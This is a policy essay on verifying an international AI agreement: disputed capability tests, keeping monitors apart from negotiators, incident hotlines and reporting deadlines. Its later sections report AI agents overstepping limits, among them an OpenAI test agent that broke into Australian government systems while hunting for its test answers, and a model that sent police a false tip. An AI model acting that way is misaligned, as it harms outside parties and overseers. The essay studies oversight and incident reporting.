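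A later METR study inside Anthropic estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. This study had a more serious problem, because the published version left out some of the findings behind these conclusions, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Naam cites two economists who think that higher spending explains much of the increase, but outsiders can't test either view against the missing evidence. An agreement could let companies remove only genuine secrets. Someone trusted by both governments would read the full text and state publicly whether the cuts affected the conclusion.

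The agreement should set a deadline for repeating disputed tests. Two teams working at the same time could repeat a test in two weeks, compare results for another two and write their report in the fifth week. A limit of 45 days would therefore leave some time to deal with broken equipment. It would be too short for writing and timing 100 new tasks, so it could rule out the one test that might settle the question. A deadline also gives a guilty government a reason to delay access until time runs out. The agreement could remove that reason by requiring consultations to begin on day 45 whether or not the tests are finished.

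**The rest is a matter for political judgement.** At this stage the governments should know what they still disagree about. How much the disagreement matters depends on what they are deciding. Suppose missing a dangerous model would do 50 units of harm, a consultation would do one, and halting the model's development would do 20. If either step would prevent the harm from a dangerous model, a consultation is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1/50, or 2%, and a halt when it is above 20/50, or 40%.

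If a model over the 40-hour limit counts as dangerous, the strict scoring rule gives about a 2.5% chance that this model is dangerous, and the lenient one gives about 75%. Either figure justifies a consultation, so the governments could start talking without settling the argument about cheating. Only the higher figure justifies a halt, so that decision depends on the scoring rule. Governments will also disagree about the costs, particularly if one of them owns the model. They may be tempted to choose the scoring rule that supports what they already wanted to do, but this is harder to hide if the monitor has published all three readings.

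## Passing findings to negotiators and warning other governments

Monitors and negotiators who work in separate offices still have to share information. Negotiators need to know whether monitors could check each proposed clause, what access that would take and how often the answer would be wrong. Monitors need to know which facts the talks depend on. Suppose the negotiators in the case of the undeclared data centre begin to discuss a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. A thousand chips could exceed the lower limit in a month, so the monitors would need to hear about the change and start tracing chip sales to small sites instead of studying satellite pictures of large ones.

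### Questions, raw data and edits

The negotiators could send the monitors written questions before each round of talks, and the monitors could answer in writing. Both offices would keep copies, so nobody could later claim that the monitors had approved a clause they had warned against.

The wording of a negotiator's question can steer analysts towards a particular answer, even if the negotiator doesn't intend it and nobody lies. The analysts estimated that the data centre held between 20,000 and 40,000 chips. On the assumptions in that example, about 29,000 chips running for 100 days would reach the limit. If every number in the range is equally likely, there is a 55% chance that the site has enough chips to exceed the limit in that time. If a negotiator asks the analysts to drop the higher figures because they rest on a single shipping record, the range becomes 20,000 to 30,000 and the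 chance falls to 11%.

Some forensic laboratories reduce this kind of pressure by having examiners describe a crime-scene fingerprint before they see the suspect's. Analysts could record their chip count before they learn how many chips would break the limit.

Raw data should stay with the monitors. A negotiator who shows the other side a satellite photograph may reveal how good the satellite is, and officials who can browse unsorted reports may pick the ones that suit them. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a policy office in the Pentagon wrote its own assessments of Iraq's links to al-Qaeda, which claimed stronger links than the intelligence agencies did. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2007 that this was inappropriate, though not illegal. But negotiators who never see any evidence can't check the analysts' conclusions. A reasonable compromise would let one or two technical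 advisers on the delegation examine the raw data and question the analysts, but not issue rival assessments.

Negotiators should also be able to correct a draft finding that misdescribes the treaty text, but not to change an estimate or the confidence assigned to it. If they disagree, they can attach an objection.

Deciding when to publish a finding during talks is harder. In August 1979, while the US Senate was considering the SALT II treaty on strategic weapons, Senator Frank Church announced that the Soviet Union had a combat brigade in Cuba. The news caused an uproar and delayed the Senate's work on the treaty. Officials then established that Soviet troops had been there since the early 1960s, and that the intelligence agencies had known about them and largely forgotten. The brigade wasn't the only reason the treaty was never ratified, since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December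 ended any prospect of ratification, but the treaty's supporters had already lost several weeks they couldn't spare.

If the monitoring office published on fixed dates, neither delegation could treat the timing of a report as a threat. The office could report to the head of government as soon as it had a finding, publish every three months, and produce one more assessment before anyone signed an agreement. A scheduled report might still appear in an awkward week, but both delegations would know it was coming.

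### UN inspectors in Iraq, 1991–1998

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The commission was separate from any negotiation, and for several years it did well. Its inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. In 1995 they confronted Iraq with evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme it had denied for four years.

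The commission could not have done this without national intelligence agencies. It had no satellites, so the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and several governments supplied tips. Iraqi officials often moved documents and equipment before inspectors arrived, so from 1996 the inspectors listened to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how the officials did it. The United States took over much of this eavesdropping in 1998. In 1999, The Washington Post reported that American agents had also hidden listening devices in the commission's camera network without telling the commission.

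Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the accusation turned out to be partly true. Governments were right to give the inspectors information about weapons, but the information they received in return did harm, because some of it concerned the Iraqi military in general and could be used to plan bombing. An AI inspectorate would face the same danger in data centres that also do military work. Its rules should let governments submit tips but receive only findings about the agreement.

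Diplomacy weakened the commission in a different way. By early 1998 Iraq was keeping inspectors out of eight "presidential sites", with more than a thousand buildings in all, and the United States was threatening air strikes. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum on February 23. Iraq promised full access, but diplomats would accompany the inspectors at the eight sites, under a special group whose head Annan appointed. The first visits took place more than a month later, which gave Iraq time to clear the buildings, and the inspectors found them largely empty.

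In August Iraq stopped cooperating with new inspections, and at the end of October it stopped the routine monitoring. Richard Butler, the commission's chairman, reported in December that Iraq was not cooperating. His staff left on December 16, hours before American and British air strikes began, and the commission never went back.

There are good arguments for both decisions. Without any help from intelligence agencies, inspectors would have known only what Iraq chose to show them. Annan postponed a bombing campaign by ten months and got inspectors into places they had never entered. The diplomats who went with them had no power to stop a search. The palaces probably hadn't concealed any stockpiles, since searchers found none after the 2003 invasion. The main damage was to the inspectors' authority. Iraq had refused access and obtained special rules from the inspectors' superior, so it had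 good reason to refuse again.

### The IAEA's head and Iran

At the IAEA, the director general both negotiates access and signs the reports, two jobs that were divided between Annan and Butler. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who became director general in December 2019, has spent much of his term doing both in the case of Iran.

In February 2021, when Iran was about to restrict inspections in response to American sanctions, Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, went to Tehran and agreed on a temporary arrangement. The agency's cameras would go on recording, but Iran would keep the recordings and hand them over only if the two sides revived the 2015 nuclear deal. They didn't, and the agency never received the recordings. After the agency's Board criticised Iran in June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras. The agency later acknowledged that it could no longer reconstruct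 how many centrifuges Iran had built to enrich uranium.

Grossi returned to Tehran in November 2024. Iran offered to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, if the Board did not pass another critical resolution. Only the Board, not Grossi, could meet that condition. Within days the Board passed a critical resolution, and Iran expanded its enrichment instead.

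Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported on May 31, 2025, that Iran had just over 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The agency's Board found Iran non-compliant on June 12, and Israel attacked the next morning. Iranian officials accused Grossi of giving the attackers a pretext. A few days into the war, he said publicly that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, and a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry complained that he had said it too late. The May report had already stated that the agency had no credible indication of an ongoing, undeclared weapons programme of the kind it had found in the past, but few people outside the agency seem to have noticed. A monitoring office that expects others to act on its findings should state in the first paragraph of a report what it has not found.

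Iran suspended cooperation in July, and the inspectors left. On September 9 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume. European governments had already begun restoring UN sanctions, which took effect again later that month. In November, after another critical vote by the Board, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

Grossi's defenders can point out that inspectors need access, and that foreign ministers would not negotiate it with a technician. Diplomacy also doesn't seem to have softened his reports, since they became more critical of Iran as the talks went on. But a reader can't easily tell whether the head of an agency chose a phrase because it is accurate or because he has talks in Tehran the following week. Critics of his reports gained another reason to question them in 2025, when Argentina nominated him for UN secretary-general, because any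 permanent member of the Security Council can veto his candidacy.

An AI agency could divide these tasks between an envoy, who would negotiate access, and the chief inspector, who would sign the technical report and send it to the member states without needing the director's approval. A suspected country might prefer to deal with the director, who can offer more. The agency could allow this as long as it published every access agreement in full and never bargained over what the inspectors report.

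### A message centre outside the negotiations

Governments sometimes need to share information before the next report or round of talks. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centers opened in 1988, staffed day and night. Watch officers exchange the notices that treaties require, such as the date and place of a missile test, mostly in agreed formats that they can translate quickly. They don't negotiate treaties or judge compliance. The two countries' leaders have had a separate hotline since 1963.

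Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who promoted the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, wanted them to do more, including joint planning for nuclear terrorism. The American and Soviet governments agreed only to exchange messages, which is probably one reason the centres lasted. Under the New START treaty alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices in 12 years, or about six a day. Most were routine, but sending them kept the equipment working and the staff in practice.

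In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for inquiries about serious hacking incidents as well, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Russia stopped sending New START notices in 2023 but kept sending notices of missile launches, which a different agreement requires. In November 2024, when relations were at their worst in decades, it notified Washington shortly before firing a new type of missile at Ukraine.

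A message centre passes on only what governments choose to send and can't detect anything itself. An AI version would have the same shortcomings, but it would cost little, and governments could open it before they agreed on any limits to AI development.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have promised each other an incident channel, a dedicated line for warning the other government of a serious AI incident. It grew out of a meeting between the two presidents at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times reports that the first talks, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. Four people who attended recalled that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The two presidents nevertheless agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control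 of nuclear weapons.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but he said it wasn't particularly interested. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, alarmed both governments. Officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China in May.

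Trump and Xi agreed on the channel in Washington that September, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, compares the two official statements. The American statement refers to "super intelligence" and promises another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese statement refers to AI and promises it "in November 2026". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the American term, though the Chinese text doesn't use it. Berkowitz also noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what a notice would contain.

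Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handled much of the preparation, gave more detail in New York on November 10. He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and expected the governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel for serious incidents, which suggests it was not yet working.

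Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying both that a human must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that a human must be involved before the launch of any "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second probably wouldn't. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so nobody can check which version the presidents meant. Even with a text, monitors could rarely tell from outside whether a person had approved an attack.

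By early December 2026, neither government appeared to have announced staff for the incident channel, a threshold for using it, or a first formal session of the dialogue. They may have settled some of this privately, but a duty officer can't apply a threshold that only a few senior officials know.

### What would count as an incident

Specialists whom VOA interviewed before the Shenzhen meeting suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting nuclear command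 should quickly reach both leaders.

Most of the known cases of 2026 would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. An agent that broke into a government website but damaged nothing, for example, would meet only Triolo's. A low threshold would produce many trivial messages, although the experience of the risk reduction centres suggests that routine messages are useful. One solution would be for technical staff to exchange a weekly list of minor incidents, with immediate calls reserved for serious ones.

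The two governments also need shared definitions. In October 2026 three American agencies, for standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, published voluntary guidance that supplies some. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The event counts even if it harms no outsider. The guidance does not treat an attacker tricking the agent into misbehaving as the primary cause of a control incident. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident.

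A Chinese national standards committee proposed its own terms in September 2025, in version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The framework grades risks by how capable a system is, and where and how widely people use it. It also lists loss of human control as a risk, which the Chinese delegates in Geneva had treated as academic. The American terms classify an incident mainly by its cause, and the Chinese terms by its seriousness. A common form could have a box for each, plus a third for what the sender doesn't yet know. The sender may need weeks to work out the cause, but the other government mainly wants to know at once whether its systems are in danger.

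A warning to a rival also has to be believable. If Washington told Beijing that an American company's AI agent had entered a Chinese ministry's computers by accident, Chinese officials might suspect a spying operation that had gone wrong. Promptly showing them how the agent got in would be more convincing than an apology, because spies would not want to reveal a route that the ministry could then close.

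Triolo told VOA that America and China would first need domestic systems for companies to report serious incidents, and probably some dedicated technical staff. The staff should work in whichever office receives those reports. That rules out America's testing centre and China's association of AI institutes, because neither can require companies to report.

The channel should also be separate from the trade talks that Bessent leads, so that a dispute over chips doesn't shut it down. This is a real danger, as the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on November 16, two days before the Shenzhen summit opened. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. More than a year later, the two countries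 agreed to restore it, but they rarely used it. Their defence officials held the first meeting of a new group on crisis communication on November 2 and 3, 2026, but announced no specific agreements.

### Eighty-four days

Australia's experience in 2026 shows that warnings can travel slowly even between friendly countries. On June 18 (June 19 in Canberra), an OpenAI agent in pre-release testing entered an online statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, while looking for answers to its test questions. According to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), by Bot Mutiny, a blog that relies on press reports, the agent found a way to make the server run its instructions without an account or password, and reached four government systems. OpenAI said the agent saw no personal health records.

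Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach for almost two months. The company found it while reviewing old test records after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament, dates the company's first record of the breach to August 12 at the latest. OpenAI then investigated for four weeks, intending to send a complete account. On September 10 it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

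| Period | Days | What held up the warning | What might have shortened the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 18 to August 12 | 55 | OpenAI had not noticed the breach | Automatic alerts when a test agent reaches an outside system |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation | A duty to send a first report within 72 hours |
| September 10 to 11 | 1 | Staff checked the inbox once a day | A contact point staffed day and night |
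| September 11 to 15 | 4 | Services Australia had not told the country's signals intelligence agency | One national office that receives all such warnings |
| September 15 to 22 | 7 | Services Australia had not asked OpenAI for details | Technical staff with a duty to follow up |

The first two rows add up to the 84 days between the breach and the email. The later delays were Australia's own, and they were shorter but still long. Information Age reports that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Bot Mutiny adds that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive earlier in September, and that Marles said the breach didn't come up. A duty officer with a standard reporting form would be a much better channel for such warnings than a minister's meeting.

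With a 72-hour reporting rule and an office that shared warnings at once, Australia's signals agency would have heard by about August 15, a month earlier than it did but still 58 days after the breach. No reporting duty could have shortened most of the delay, because it came before the company knew there was anything to report.

In July an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer notes that the police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which also came before the discovery.

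Better detection depends on the companies' own controls. The American guidance recommends keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter and reconstructing what the agents did. On December 3, six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. By then, they are also to announce a process for keeping models from reaching other systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could test the alerts by sending a harmless agent outside its permitted area and measuring how long the company took to notice.

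OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He also supported mandatory reporting.

### Duties to report

Three days later the White House announced what sounded like such a duty. Anthropic had just told the State Department that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications on the department's public website between May and August. The model was supposed to complete a practice form, but used the real one when the practice form didn't load. The department processed none of the applications. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the response of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which said that AI companies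 "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional".

The statement mentioned no penalties, and its legal basis is doubtful. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter under which the task force would only examine whether to require such notices by law. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on October 17 Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, was still working out the reporting process and considering mandatory rules. Companies that want to stay on good terms with the government will probably comply anyway, but they can decide what counts as an incident.

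Other rules have clearer deadlines. The next table sets them against the Australian case.

| Rule | Deadline after discovery | Weakness in the Australian case |
|---|---|---|
| California law, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Aimed mainly at deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and reports go to California |
| New York law, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Not yet in force, and reports will go to New York |
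| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary, and the model was not on the EU market |
| US task force's statement, October 2026 | "Immediately" | No stated penalty, and no explicit duty to tell a foreign government |

If the October statement had applied in August, it might have spared the US government, but no other, most of the 29-day wait while OpenAI investigated. The statement says companies should work with the owners of affected systems but doesn't mention foreign owners. The US government would then have had to tell the Australian government, which it could have done easily through their intelligence partnership, but it has no such habit with the Chinese government. A simple rule would cover both cases. The company would tell its own government and the victim at the same time, wherever the victim is, and the two governments'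 contact points would confirm to each other that the message had arrived.

Companies have a reason to resist any rule of this kind. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed and when the engineers knew, which is what a prosecutor or an injured party would want to know. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 by having pilots send reports of close calls to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days.

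By contrast, one of the Super Intelligence Force's leaders runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court, and Clayton describes the task force as a "cop on the beat". Companies may therefore tell it as little as they can. An AI monitoring office could receive the reports and pass on the technical lessons, while regulators pursued cases with evidence they gathered themselves. The protection from penalties should cover only accidents that a company reports on time, and victims should keep their right to compensation. Under a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI's email of September 10 would have been 26 days too late to qualify.
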